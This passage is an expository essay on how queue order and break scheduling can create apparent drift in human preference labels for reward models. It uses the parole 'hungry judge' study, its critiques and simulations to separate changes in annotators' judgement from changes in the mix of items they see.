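# Order and scheduling effects in human preference labelling for reward models

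## Preference labels, labelling queues and two meanings of drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their output. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A project manager or software sets the order in which annotators make their choices.

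Choices near the end of a shift may differ from those near the start, with more ties, for example, or more wins for the longer response. The annotators may have grown tired and begun to judge differently, or the later comparisons may have been different. The dispute over the "hungry judge" study of parole rulings, in which favourable decisions became rarer as a meal break approached, involves the same ambiguity. A labelling project needs to know the cause because it should shorten shifts if annotators are tired, but shuffle the comparisons if the schedule is uneven.

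### From a choice to a score

A preference label is a person's recorded choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. A comparison is the item the person judges, made up of one prompt and its two responses. Early work used video instead of text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds on the average pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. A preference put full weight on one clip, and a tie put half on each. Pairs the contractor could not compare were left out of the database.

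Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so a lapse of attention at one point in the queue can affect 36 labels. The team found that pairs from a single ranking were so correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all pairs into one dataset, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

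The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only differences count. The formula is a convenient approximation, and using it doesn't require believing that human values are literally a single number.

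The model also has no term for the annotator, the hour, or the previous comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the model's assumptions, and notes that they often fail in practice. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that the person responds at random. That assumption fails if an annotator grows more careless over an afternoon.

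People make preference judgements under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. With that much disagreement, a change in working conditions or in which comparisons people see could shift many of the labels.

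### How the queue decides what comes when

A comparison's position is its place in an annotator's session or queue, counted from the start. A session is a stretch of labelling by one person between two breaks. Commercial platforms differ in how they assign items to positions. The default in Labelbox's *Labeling queue* is first in, first out, but a manager can override it by giving items a priority from 1 to 5, which immediately reorders the queue. Encord lists tasks by descending priority. Label Studio offers three orders under automatic assignment, according to HumanSignal's *Project settings*: by task number, at random (which somebody has to select), or by uncertainty, starting with the items on which a connected model is least confident.

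Christiano and colleagues ordered pairs by uncertainty, sending people those on which an ensemble of reward predictors disagreed most. They kept training the predictors on the labels as they arrived, so the pairs a contractor saw late in the project depended on the answers contractors had given earlier.

Skipping also changes the order of the queue. Label Studio can send a skipped task to the bottom of the same annotator's queue, which fills the last positions with tasks that person wanted to avoid. It can also pass the task to another annotator, or drop it. If the project asks for only one label per task, Label Studio can mark a dropped task as completed, so the item never receives a label. HumanSignal mentions annotators who search the queue for the easiest tasks in its advice on how long to reserve tasks. When certain kinds of item are lost or postponed near the end of a session, this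 selective dropout changes the mix of items that remains there.

Quality control also creates patterns in the labels. Label Studio can start with tasks that already have a verified answer, pause annotators who fail them, and assign extra annotators to tasks on which earlier labels disagree. Pausing alone can produce a trend, because average agreement with the verified answers rises once the weaker annotators have gone, even if no individual has improved.

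Batch composition, meaning the mix of prompts, topics, difficulty and model versions in a batch, is unlikely to stay fixed over a labelling contract. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes vendors who deliver weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. Buyers use the first weeks to settle goals and methods, and expect to throw out a larger share of the early data than of the later data. They also want responses from the current family of models, so new model versions enter the comparisons as training proceeds.

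### Same comparison, different label; different comparison, same judge

People use the word "drift" for two things. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the book, lists among the failings of utility theory that preferences drift during and after labelling, meaning that what people prefer changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes looking for label distributions that drift with time on task, which an analyst can plot. It is safer to use the word only in the second sense, for any change in average labels along position or calendar time, whatever its cause.

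An order effect is a real change in how someone judges the same comparison because of its position or what came before it. For example, an annotator might compare two answers to a tax question, one short and correct, the other long and wrong in its last paragraph. At position 5 in the queue, she might read both to the end and pick the short one, but at position 180 she might skim them and pick the long one. An order effect is a carryover effect if the preceding items caused it, as when a run of terrible answers makes the long one look good.

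A scheduling artefact is drift without any such change. For example, a manager uploads 100 arithmetic prompts and then 100 requests for poems. The annotator agrees with the reference labels on nearly all the arithmetic but only 60% of the poetry, so a plot of agreement against position drops sharply at item 101. If the manager uploads the poetry first, the plot rises there instead, even though every comparison gets the same label.

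The two kinds of drift can occur together and can cancel each other out. If annotators improve with practice while the queue grows harder, the trend line can stay flat even though their judgement has changed.

### Splitting a trend in two

Let c stand for a kind of comparison, P(c|t) for the share of kind c among the comparisons at position t, and m(c,t) for the average label of that kind at that position. The "label" here can be any outcome in numerical form, such as 1 for agreement with a reference and 0 for disagreement. The overall average at t is Σ P(c|t)·m(c,t), with the sum running over kinds. Subtract the same expression for an earlier position s, then add and subtract Σ P(c|t)·m(c,s), and the difference becomes

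Σ [P(c|t) − P(c|s)] · m(c,s) + Σ P(c|t) · [m(c,t) − m(c,s)].

The sum on the left measures the effect of composition by holding the average label for each kind at its earlier value and letting only the mix change. The sum on the right measures changed judgement by holding the mix at its later value and letting only the average label within each kind change. Demographers face the same problem when a country's crude death rate rises because its population has grown older, although the risk of death at every age has not changed. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a formula of this type for change in a population average and apply it to death rates in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

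An example with invented numbers illustrates the labelling version. Annotators agree with the reference on 90% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones. Easy comparisons make up 80% of the queue early in the session and 30% late in the session. Overall agreement therefore falls from 84% to 69%, entirely because the mix of easy and hard comparisons changed. If agreement on hard comparisons also slips to 55% by the end, the total fall is 18.5 points, with 15 due to the changed mix and 3.5 due to changed judgement.

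That split depends on the choice of weights. If we instead weight the change in judgement by the early mix, in which only a fifth of comparisons were hard, changed judgement contributes 1 point and composition 17.5. Both splits add up to the same total and neither is uniquely correct, which is a reason to choose the weights before looking at the data. If judgement has not changed for any kind of comparison, both splits give it zero.

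The larger difficulty is with c. The formula separates judgement from composition only if comparisons of the same kind are alike, and an analyst can sort them only by recorded features. Suppose prompts are logged as "coding" with no further detail. Among coding comparisons, annotators agree with the reference on 95% of pairs where one answer is clearly better and on 55% of close pairs. If the clear pairs make up three quarters of the coding items early on and a quarter later, agreement on "coding" drops from 85% to 65%. Under the formula, the whole drop counts as changed judgement, although only the composition has changed.

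Adjusting for topic in a regression has the same problem. The features most likely to govern placement, such as how close the two responses are or how tedious they look to the person deciding whether to skip, are also the least likely to be recorded in the dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets typically contain prompts, responses, labels and often timestamps, but that annotator identities are less reliably available, and breaks, workload and detailed routing logs are usually missing. They would count drift that survives controls for topic, model version and changes of instructions as support for their hypothesis that strain alters what annotators reward. Such drift would give the hypothesis some support, but those controls leave out how close the two responses are. They also say that a causal reading of their prediction about exposure needs a design that separates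 exposure from task composition.

Annotator identity also belongs in c. If only people who stayed long enough reach position 300, a plot that pools annotators compares different groups of people at its two ends. Adjusting for every available variable doesn't help either. Annotators who tire may answer faster, for example, so holding speed constant would remove part of the effect under study.

The cleanest way to make c narrow enough is to define it as a single item that the same person judges twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or timing data needed for this.

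### What can drift in pairwise data

A pair of responses yields several measurable outcomes, and each has an innocent reading as well as a worrying one.

| Outcome | Changed judgement | Schedule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the left response | Annotators fall back on one side when tired | Close pairs, where a constant side habit matters most, come late |
| Ties | Annotators stop looking for small differences | Later pairs contain more similar responses |
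| Agreement with a reference label | Attention lapses, or practice helps | Easy items come first, or weak annotators leave |
| Wins for the longer response | Length becomes a shortcut for quality | Later prompts call for more detail |
| Wins for the newer model | Annotators learn to like its style | A better version joins a later batch |
| Time per label | Haste, fatigue or practice | Later texts are shorter or longer |

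Even when software assigns sides at random, the share of choices that go to the left response depends on the mix of pairs in the queue, unless annotators have no side habit. If the habit adds a constant 0.4 to the Bradley–Terry score difference in favour of the left response, annotators choose the left in about 60% of pairs whose scores are equal, but in only 52% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. The left share will therefore rise as a queue moves from clear pairs to close ones, even if the habit stays the same.

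Whether annotators can record a tie depends on the form. Lambert compares a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which requires a preference for one response. Without a tie option, undecided annotators have to do something else, perhaps choose the left-hand response or skip the comparison. Response length and model version also tend to be correlated if newer models write longer answers, so a rise in wins for longer answers may be a rise in wins for newer models, or the reverse. Time per label is hard to interpret without knowing how the tool measures it. Labelbox, for example, stops its timer after five minutes of inactivity, so the total omits longer pauses.

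The table has no counterpart to the parole board's refusal. Refusing parole leaves the prisoner in prison, so it is the default and an obvious choice for a tired board. An annotator choosing between two responses has no such default, because left and right are interchangeable. A tired annotator might favour the longer text, the first one on the page, or the tie button if there is one. The parole dispute therefore can't be used to predict which way preference labels would move. However, both settings raise the same problem of inference, which is to work out whether a trend along a queue reflects a change in the judge or in the cases.

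## Court records: the hungry judge study and the dispute over case order

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steeply as a judge worked through a session and recovered after each meal break. The study covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two parole boards that served four major Israeli prisons and handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judge on each board. A judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, which split the day into three sessions.

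At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. That share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and went back to about 65% after the break.

About 78% of these rulings were on parole requests. The rest were on other requests from prisoners or parolees, such as a transfer to another prison or the removal of a tracking device. Deferrals made up 48.4% of the refusals and led to a review about a month later on average. Danziger and colleagues counted a deferral as a refusal because it left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

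The low point of the curve is based on few cases. The judges took the morning break after 2 to 28 cases, with an average of 7.8, so only unusually long sessions reached the late positions. For this reason the researchers plotted only the first 95% of the data from each session. They note in their supplement that plotting the first 80% gives a fall of about 45 points instead of 65, so nearly a third of the drop comes from the late positions, which have the fewest cases.

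### The case for treating the order as arbitrary

Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression to check whether the recorded features of the cases could explain the trend. They controlled for the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and they gave each judge a separate baseline. Some versions also included the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges had a quota to fill. A case's position still predicted the ruling. In the middle session, for example, the odds of a favourable ruling fell by about 19% with each further case.

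However, these controls could not have removed much of a spurious trend, because adjusting for a feature removes such a trend only if the feature both changes along the queue and predicts the outcome. A rehabilitation programme was available to 98.3% of prisoners, so that feature hardly varied. Severity and time served had no consistent effect on the rulings. Previous imprisonments did predict the rulings, but their average was almost the same in the first three cases of a session (1.91) as in the last three (1.95).

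The argument therefore depends mostly on how the cases were ordered. The researchers gave two procedural reasons for treating the order as arbitrary. First, the judge chose when to take a break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so couldn't time breaks to separate strong cases from weak ones. Second, with rare exceptions, the order depended on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room from which they couldn't see the hearings and left by a different door, so they had no way to learn which positions were favourable.

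Surveys supported this account. None of 23 attorneys named position in the queue as an influence on rulings, and 15 of 16 board members said it was unrelated to the outcome. The researchers also calculated 20 correlations between measures of position and features of the cases. They describe four as significant, but all were small and had no consistent direction.

The surveys are good evidence that nobody deliberately manipulated the case order, but cases can end up sorted without anyone intending it. A clerk might leave prisoners without an attorney until last because no attorney is waiting for them. The rule about arrival times also doesn't cover these prisoners, since they have no attorney to arrive.

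The timing of breaks was also related to the rulings. In a supplementary regression, features of the latest case did not predict a break, but judges were more likely to take one when they had granted a larger share of requests that day. Sessions with many favourable rulings would therefore tend to end early, and the late positions would come mostly from sessions with many refusals. This would be a form of selective dropout, which Glöckner (2016) simulates in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*.

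Danziger and colleagues speculated that the decline reflects mental depletion, the idea that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest or food can restore. A depleted judge would fall back on the easier option, which seemed to be refusal. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, with written verdicts of about 47 words, while favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes and about 90 words. When a regression included both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. That hints that deciding tired the judges more than the passing of time did, although the two measures were closely correlated. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured the judges' mental resources or mood. They also couldn't separate the effect of rest from the effect of food, because every break was a meal.

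### Prisoners without a lawyer

Later in 2011, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the assumption that cases were heard in an arbitrary order in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, a letter to the same journal. They drew on the original data, further decisions they had collected, and interviews with people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge. They concluded that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison afterwards. Within each session, it usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last.

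According to the letter's figures, quoted in Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), prisoners without counsel made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with counsel. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

If a board hears represented prisoners before unrepresented ones, the success rate falls even if the judge stays fresh. A labelling queue that puts arithmetic before poetry creates the same scheduling artefact. But by the letter's own figures, hearing represented prisoners first can explain only part of the decline. Going from a group in which everyone has a lawyer to one in which nobody does would lower the success rate from 35% to 15%, a fall of 20 points. The reported fall was about 65 points, and the 65% success rate at the start of a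 session is far above the average for either group. Something else must have contributed, such as the lawyers' choice of order, the timing of breaks, other differences between the prisoners, or a real change in the judges.

In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to their data and reran all their regressions. Position and meal breaks still predicted the rulings, even when they left out deferrals. They pointed out that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard could not have run this test because their dataset did not contain the order of cases. Shared lawyers were too rare to matter, with 39 instances of a lawyer having two clients on the same day and 4 of a lawyer having three, which is less than one a day. Danziger and colleagues said their count was lower than the letter's because they had left out cases that the prosecution and defence had already settled.

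The reply is weaker on the grouping of cases by prison, because the researchers knew which prison the prisoners came from on only 5 of the 50 days. On those days, prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break. This is evidence against a strict rule of finishing each prison's cases before a break, but it is little help in determining the usual practice.

Chatziathanasiou mainly criticises the reply for not giving the size of the effect after the researchers controlled for representation. The omission matters because position could remain a significant predictor even if the decline had halved. Glöckner had already made the same complaint, and thought it unlikely that the effect had stayed the same size. He added that controlling for a feature may not remove all of its influence if researchers measure it in rough categories or with error. Chatziathanasiou concludes that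 there is no hungry judge effect, which is more than the evidence supports. The criticisms show that the study fails to establish an effect of tiredness or hunger, but a smaller one could still exist.

### Newer records from the same setting

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing numbers. Two of its four authors had worked on the original study, and the team collected new records of 804 parole rulings from the same setting, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008. In these records, the share of successful requests falls from about 60% to about 30% over a session, roughly half the decline in the original study. The team suggests that one reason for the smaller decline could be that they kept the last 5% of cases.

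Deferrals may be another reason. Meier and colleagues left 779 deferred cases out of their main analysis and found that deferrals became more common later in a session. When researchers count a deferral as a refusal, as the original study did, a rise in deferrals looks like a fall in favourable rulings. Counting skipped comparisons as disagreements with the reference label would create the same problem in a labelling dataset.

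Prisoners with lawyers did tend to come earlier in the new records. Of the 12 features that Meier and colleagues checked, only legal representation was unevenly spread across the session. The first three cases were about 17 percentage points more likely to involve a lawyer than later cases were, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, after adjusting for other features. Multiplying the two gives about 3 points, so representation explains only a small part of the difference between early and late cases in these records. The chance of parole also fell over the session for both represented and unrepresented prisoners when the team analysed them separately.

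The team could not observe some features of the cases. They had no transcripts of the hearings and did not know whether a prisoner was still on trial for something else. They estimated that sorting on unobserved features would have to be more than three times as strong as sorting on the observed ones to explain the whole decline. This estimate is reassuring only if the observed features are a good guide to the unobserved ones.

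Meier and colleagues' main finding, on reoffending, gives some reason for doubt. They checked which prisoners had returned to prison by 2013 and found that the chance of returning was 1.1 percentage points higher for each place further back in the queue. They attribute this to prisoners heard later spending longer in prison, because judges released fewer of them early. But the same pattern would appear if the boards tended to hear higher-risk prisoners later.

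The team interprets its results as showing that early release lowered the chance of returning to prison by about 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. The margin of error is wide, but the estimate is very large given that only 42% of all prisoners in the sample returned. The team argues that these borderline prisoners may have benefited unusually strongly from leaving harsh conditions early. If riskier prisoners came later, the true effect of release could be much smaller, and part of the decline in parole would be an artefact of scheduling.

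### Is the decline too large to be tiredness?

Other critics doubted the original explanation because of the size of the decline. Glöckner compared a 65% success rate at the start of a session with 5% at the end. The odds of a favourable ruling are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, at the start and 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, at the end, so the odds ratio is about 35. Researchers can convert an odds ratio into d, a measure of the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with the formula

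d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3/π.

This gives a d of 1.96, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Glöckner contrasts it with laboratory estimates of the effect of mental depletion. A meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias put that effect between −0.10 and 0.25, and a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

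The psychologist Daniel Lakens rejected the hungry judge effect on these grounds in a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly hungry judges*. Chatziathanasiou reports that Lakens compared the size of the effect to the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands. Lakens wrote that if hunger affected people's minds this much, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

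However, d depends heavily on where the curve ends. The same formula gives much smaller values for the first 80% of each session in the original data and for the newer records.

| Records | Favourable rulings, start to end | Odds ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, as Glöckner calculates it | 65% to 5% | 35 | 1.96 |
| Original study, first 80% of each session | 65% to 20% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
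| Meier and colleagues | 60% to 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Even 0.7 is well above the laboratory estimates, although Glöckner allows that real work may exhaust people more than an experiment does. The size of the effect is a good reason to doubt that tiredness caused all of the original decline. It doesn't show what else was responsible, and the decline could still include a modest order effect alongside a large scheduling artefact.

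### A prediction that failed

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data from Levav and reproduced the decline. They then tested another prediction of the depletion theory. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, granting several requests in a row should deplete a judge more than refusing them, and so make the judge less likely to grant the next.

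Each earlier grant in a session raised the odds of another by about 43%, with position, elapsed time and the recorded features of the case held constant. This is the reverse of what depletion would predict. The original researchers had seen a similar pattern when they tested for a quota, but did not treat it as evidence against depletion.

Part of this pattern could arise from pooling different judges. If one judge's grants decline slowly and another's decline fast, a single average slope will underestimate the first judge's later grants. That judge will also have more earlier grants, so earlier grants will seem to cause later ones. To allow for this, Daljord and colleagues gave each of the eight judges a separate slope. The link with earlier grants weakened on average, and the estimates became noisy. One judge's rulings arguably fitted the theory, while two judges' rulings clearly contradicted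 it. Two other judges showed no clear pattern of declines and recoveries, although every judge in the original study had been more favourable in the first three cases of a session than in the last three.

Scheduling could also produce runs of similar rulings. If a board hears prisoners who have lawyers together, for example, favourable rulings will tend to follow one another even if earlier rulings have no influence on later ones. Daljord and colleagues assume that the order was random. The estimated effect of position hardly changed when they removed the features of the cases from the model, which is mildly reassuring, but they say that the assumption can't be tested with these data. Their result counts against one theory of how the judges changed, but doesn't show whether they changed. Daljord and colleagues accept that a more general kind of fatigue could still fit the records.

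### Legal decisions that become more lenient

*Motivational drivers for serial position effects* (2023), by Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, presents evidence that some high-stakes legal decisions become more lenient later in a sequence. A 2019 version of this work, by Meier and colleagues, describes asylum judges who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Meier and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from those for parole boards because of the type of decision, the judges or the number of cases.

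The proposed explanation is that a judge may compare each new case with the ones before it, and so pay more attention to whatever is distinctive about the new case. Unlike fatigue, this effect could occur even in a short sequence of cases.

An upward trend in favourable asylum decisions needs the same scrutiny as a downward one, since stronger cases might come later in the day. But if the judges' standards did change, then order effects don't always lower the rate of favourable decisions.

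### What the court records cannot settle

Few researchers can check these results. Glöckner writes that the original authors were willing to share their data, but that the people who had given them access prevented it. Daljord and colleagues later obtained and reanalysed all 1,112 rulings, but the data are not openly available. Meier and colleagues signed a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from sharing the newer records. Other researchers therefore can't simply calculate how much the original decline shrinks after controlling for representation.

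Even with open data, it would be unclear how the order of cases was set. According to the original study, judges heard cases in the order the attorneys arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random, although delays to prison vans or lawyers could change it. These accounts conflict, and none of the researchers had a log of who placed each case in the queue and why. The records also contain only one ruling per request, made at one point in the session, so they cannot show how the same judge would have decided the same request earlier.

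## Simulations: how a schedule alone can produce a decline

A researcher can simulate a parole judge whose standards never change and plot her rulings the way Danziger and colleagues plotted the real ones. If the simulated curve also falls, a falling curve is not enough to show that the real judges' standards changed.

### A judge who never tires

Glöckner built his simulation from figures in the original study. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, about 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, and had an ideal judge decide every one correctly. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Each session lasted up to 60 minutes. If the next case would overrun, the judge took her break and heard that case first afterwards.

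The share of her rulings that were favourable still fell steeply, from about 45% at the first position to almost none at the last few. This happened because fewer favourable cases fit into the time before a break. With 15 minutes left, the judge can start nearly any case, so she hears the usual mix. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Favourable cases are 36% of the usual mix, so they make up only about 13% of those she can still hear (0.36 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04, compared with 0.64 × 0.46 ≈ 0.29 for unfavourable cases). This is selective dropout, although she still hears the longer favourable cases after the break.

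The simulated sessions contained from 1 to 14 cases, so the eighth case might come just before the break in one session and well before it in another. This spreads the effect over many positions.

The postponed cases also explain why the share of favourable rulings is high in the first position. Out of every 100 cases, the favourable ones take 36 × 7.37 = 265 minutes and the unfavourable ones 64 × 5.21 = 333 minutes. Favourable cases fill 44% of the judge's working time, so a time limit that falls at an arbitrary moment has about a 44% chance of falling during one. The case it falls in opens the next session. In the real data, the share was also high in the second and third positions. Glöckner suggests this is because boards sometimes postponed several cases together.

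How far the curve falls depends on how much hearing times vary. The real standard deviations were about 5 minutes, but Glöckner used 2 minutes to avoid generating many negative times. He also tried a skewed distribution with a more realistic spread and reports that it led to similar conclusions. However, the settings he gives for it imply a shallower decline. With 5 minutes left, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit, so 28% of the cases that fit would be favourable. In the last minute, the share would still be about 25%. The fall to nearly zero in the main version therefore depends heavily on its narrow spread of times.

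### Stopping without looking ahead

The judge in this simulation has to know roughly how long the next case will take, though not how she will decide it. Glöckner thinks the amount of material, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer could have given real judges a rough idea. But the original researchers said judges knew no details in advance, so he also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops after finishing the case that takes her past the limit.

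This judge's curve is flat. Whether she hears a ninth case depends on how long the first eight took, and in a randomly ordered queue that time carries no information about the ninth.

The decline came back when Glöckner copied two features of the original study. He discarded the last 5% of rulings in each session, and he made each ruling weakly correlated with the one before (r = 0.10). Discarding the end of a session often removes the case that runs past the limit, which tends to be long and so is more likely to end in a favourable ruling. The resulting drop was about 15%, much smaller than for the judge with foresight. Discarding the last 5% also steepened that judge's decline, and Glöckner concludes that researchers studying position shouldn't do it.

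He concedes that his account leaves several things unexplained. The real curves started at 65%, while the simulated ones started at 45%. The real curves were also high at the start of the day, when the judge was unlikely to be hearing a case postponed from the day before, perhaps by a different panel. They fell fairly smoothly, while the simulated curves dropped at the beginning and end and flattened in between. His mechanism works through the number of cases, so it can't easily explain why elapsed time also predicted the rulings. He estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15% to 45%, depending on how much foresight the judges had. The simulation shows that a large decline can occur without any change in the judge, but it doesn't show that this happened in the parole hearings.

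### The same mechanism in a labelling queue

Annotators can predict how long an item will take more easily than judges can, because they see the length of both responses before reading them. An annotator who opens a long comparison two minutes before a break may well leave it for later.

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Every comparison has one detailed response and one brief one. Half the comparisons take 8 minutes, and annotators choose the detailed response in 70% of them. The other half take 3 minutes, and the detailed response wins 40%. Overall, it wins 55%. The queue is in random order, sessions last 20 minutes, and a comparison that doesn't fit opens the next session. Over many sessions, the averages at each position settle at these values:

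| Position | Sessions that reach it | Share of 8-minute comparisons | Detailed response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 72% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 82% | 39% | 52% |
| 4 | 23% | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 13% | 13% | 44% |
| 6 | 1% | 0% | 40% |

The first position has so many long comparisons because long ones are most often left over from the previous session. At the second position, at least 12 minutes remain, so either kind fits and the two are equally common. If the first two comparisons were both long, only 4 minutes remain and the third must be short. An annotator reaches a sixth comparison only if the first five were short, and then has time only for another short one.

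The breaks cause this pattern, but a plot of the averages would make it look as if annotators prefer detail less as they tire. A project might then shorten sessions, which would add breaks and strengthen the pattern. The labels are unaffected, because annotators eventually judge every comparison and the detailed response still wins 55% of them.

The fall of 22 points is smaller than the one in Glöckner's main simulation because the time a comparison takes is linked to the kind of comparison, not directly to which response wins, and this applies to preference labels generally. In Glöckner's simulation, the time a case takes is linked directly to the ruling, so the rate of favourable rulings is zero when only unfavourable cases fit in the time left. In the labelling example, the detailed response wins 40% of one kind of comparison and 70% of the other, so the average stays within that range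 however completely the schedule sorts long comparisons from short ones.

### Two ways of counting the end of a session

An analyst might instead compare the last label of each session, whatever its position, with the rest. In the example, these last labels average 55%, the same as the overall rate, so the apparent loss of interest in detail disappears.

The two results differ because they weight sessions differently. The average at position 6 covers the 1% of sessions that got that far, all of them made up of short comparisons. The average of last labels counts every session once. About 18% of sessions end after two comparisons, both long, and their last label favours the detailed response 70% of the time. Another 59% end after three comparisons, and their last label favours it 54% of the time. These rates offset the lower ones in longer sessions.

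Short comparisons fit more easily into the remaining minutes of a session, but long ones are more likely to use up the time and so end it. These opposing effects on which comparison comes last cancel exactly here, but only by coincidence. If sessions lasted 10 minutes, the average by position would fall from 59% at the first position to 40% at the second, while last labels would average 59%, which is above the overall rate. The preference for detail would then appear to fall when labels are averaged by position, but to rise when last labels are compared with the overall rate.

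The stopping rule matters too. Suppose annotators finish their current comparison when the 20 minutes are up, and start the next session with a new one. The average is now 55% at every position, but the last label of each session averages 60%, because a long comparison is more likely to be under way when time runs out. If the project discards every session's last label as a precaution against tiredness, that alone creates a 15-point decline, with the remaining labels averaging 55%, 55%, 53%, 46%, 40% and 40% at positions 1 to 6.

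Real records of online behaviour contain similar reversals. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a study of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website. Answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best answer. But among sessions with the same number of answers, acceptance fell with each further answer. People who wrote good answers tended to have longer sessions, so they wrote a larger share of the late answers. In a study of Facebook, users seemed to spend more time on each item as a session went on, but within sessions of equal length they spent less.

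Lerman recommends a shuffle test for such cases. In the Stack Exchange data, the researchers kept each person's answers in order but shuffled the time gaps between them, which moved the session boundaries. The upward trend remained in the pooled data, even though the shuffle had made each answer's place in its session partly arbitrary. Within sessions of equal length, the trends largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the pooled trend came from mixing different people.

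Comparing sessions of equal length does not fully solve the problem. In the labelling example where annotators postpone long comparisons, it works for every position except the first. Sessions with three comparisons average 63%, 54% and 54%. Whether such a session ends after three depends on their total time, not their order, so the second and third positions have the same mix of comparisons. But if annotators instead finish the comparison they are working on when time runs out, grouping by length creates a small trend even though the pooled curve is flat. Sessions with four comparisons average 57% at the first three positions and 60% at the last, because the last comparison is the one that ended the session. An analyst therefore needs to know how sessions end before deciding whether to group them by length.

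### When the mix changes

The mix can also change along a queue for reasons other than breaks, as in the earlier example of easy and hard comparisons. Suppose agreement with a reference label is 80% on coding comparisons and 60% on requests for advice. If the mix moves from 70% coding and 30% advice to 30% coding and 70% advice, average agreement falls from 74% to 66%.

With two kinds of comparison, the artefact equals the change in the mix times the gap between the kinds, here 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. It therefore requires both a change in the mix and a gap between the kinds. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives the same two requirements for the general case in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within every subgroup.

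Shuffling the upload file doesn't guarantee that early and late positions contain the same kinds of comparison. In Glöckner's simulations, cases arrived in random order, but the timing of breaks still made the mix of cases differ between early and late positions.

### When earlier answers choose the next pair

In some queues, earlier labels affect which pairs come next. The best-studied example comes from school examinations. In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of student work, and software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The adaptive version uses earlier results to select pairs that seem close in quality, because an easily predicted result adds little information.

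Its supporters reported very high reliability from relatively few judgements. The usual statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = (variance of estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of estimated scores.

If examiners chose at random, the reliability coefficient should be close to zero. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate it above 0.8 even when the data are random.

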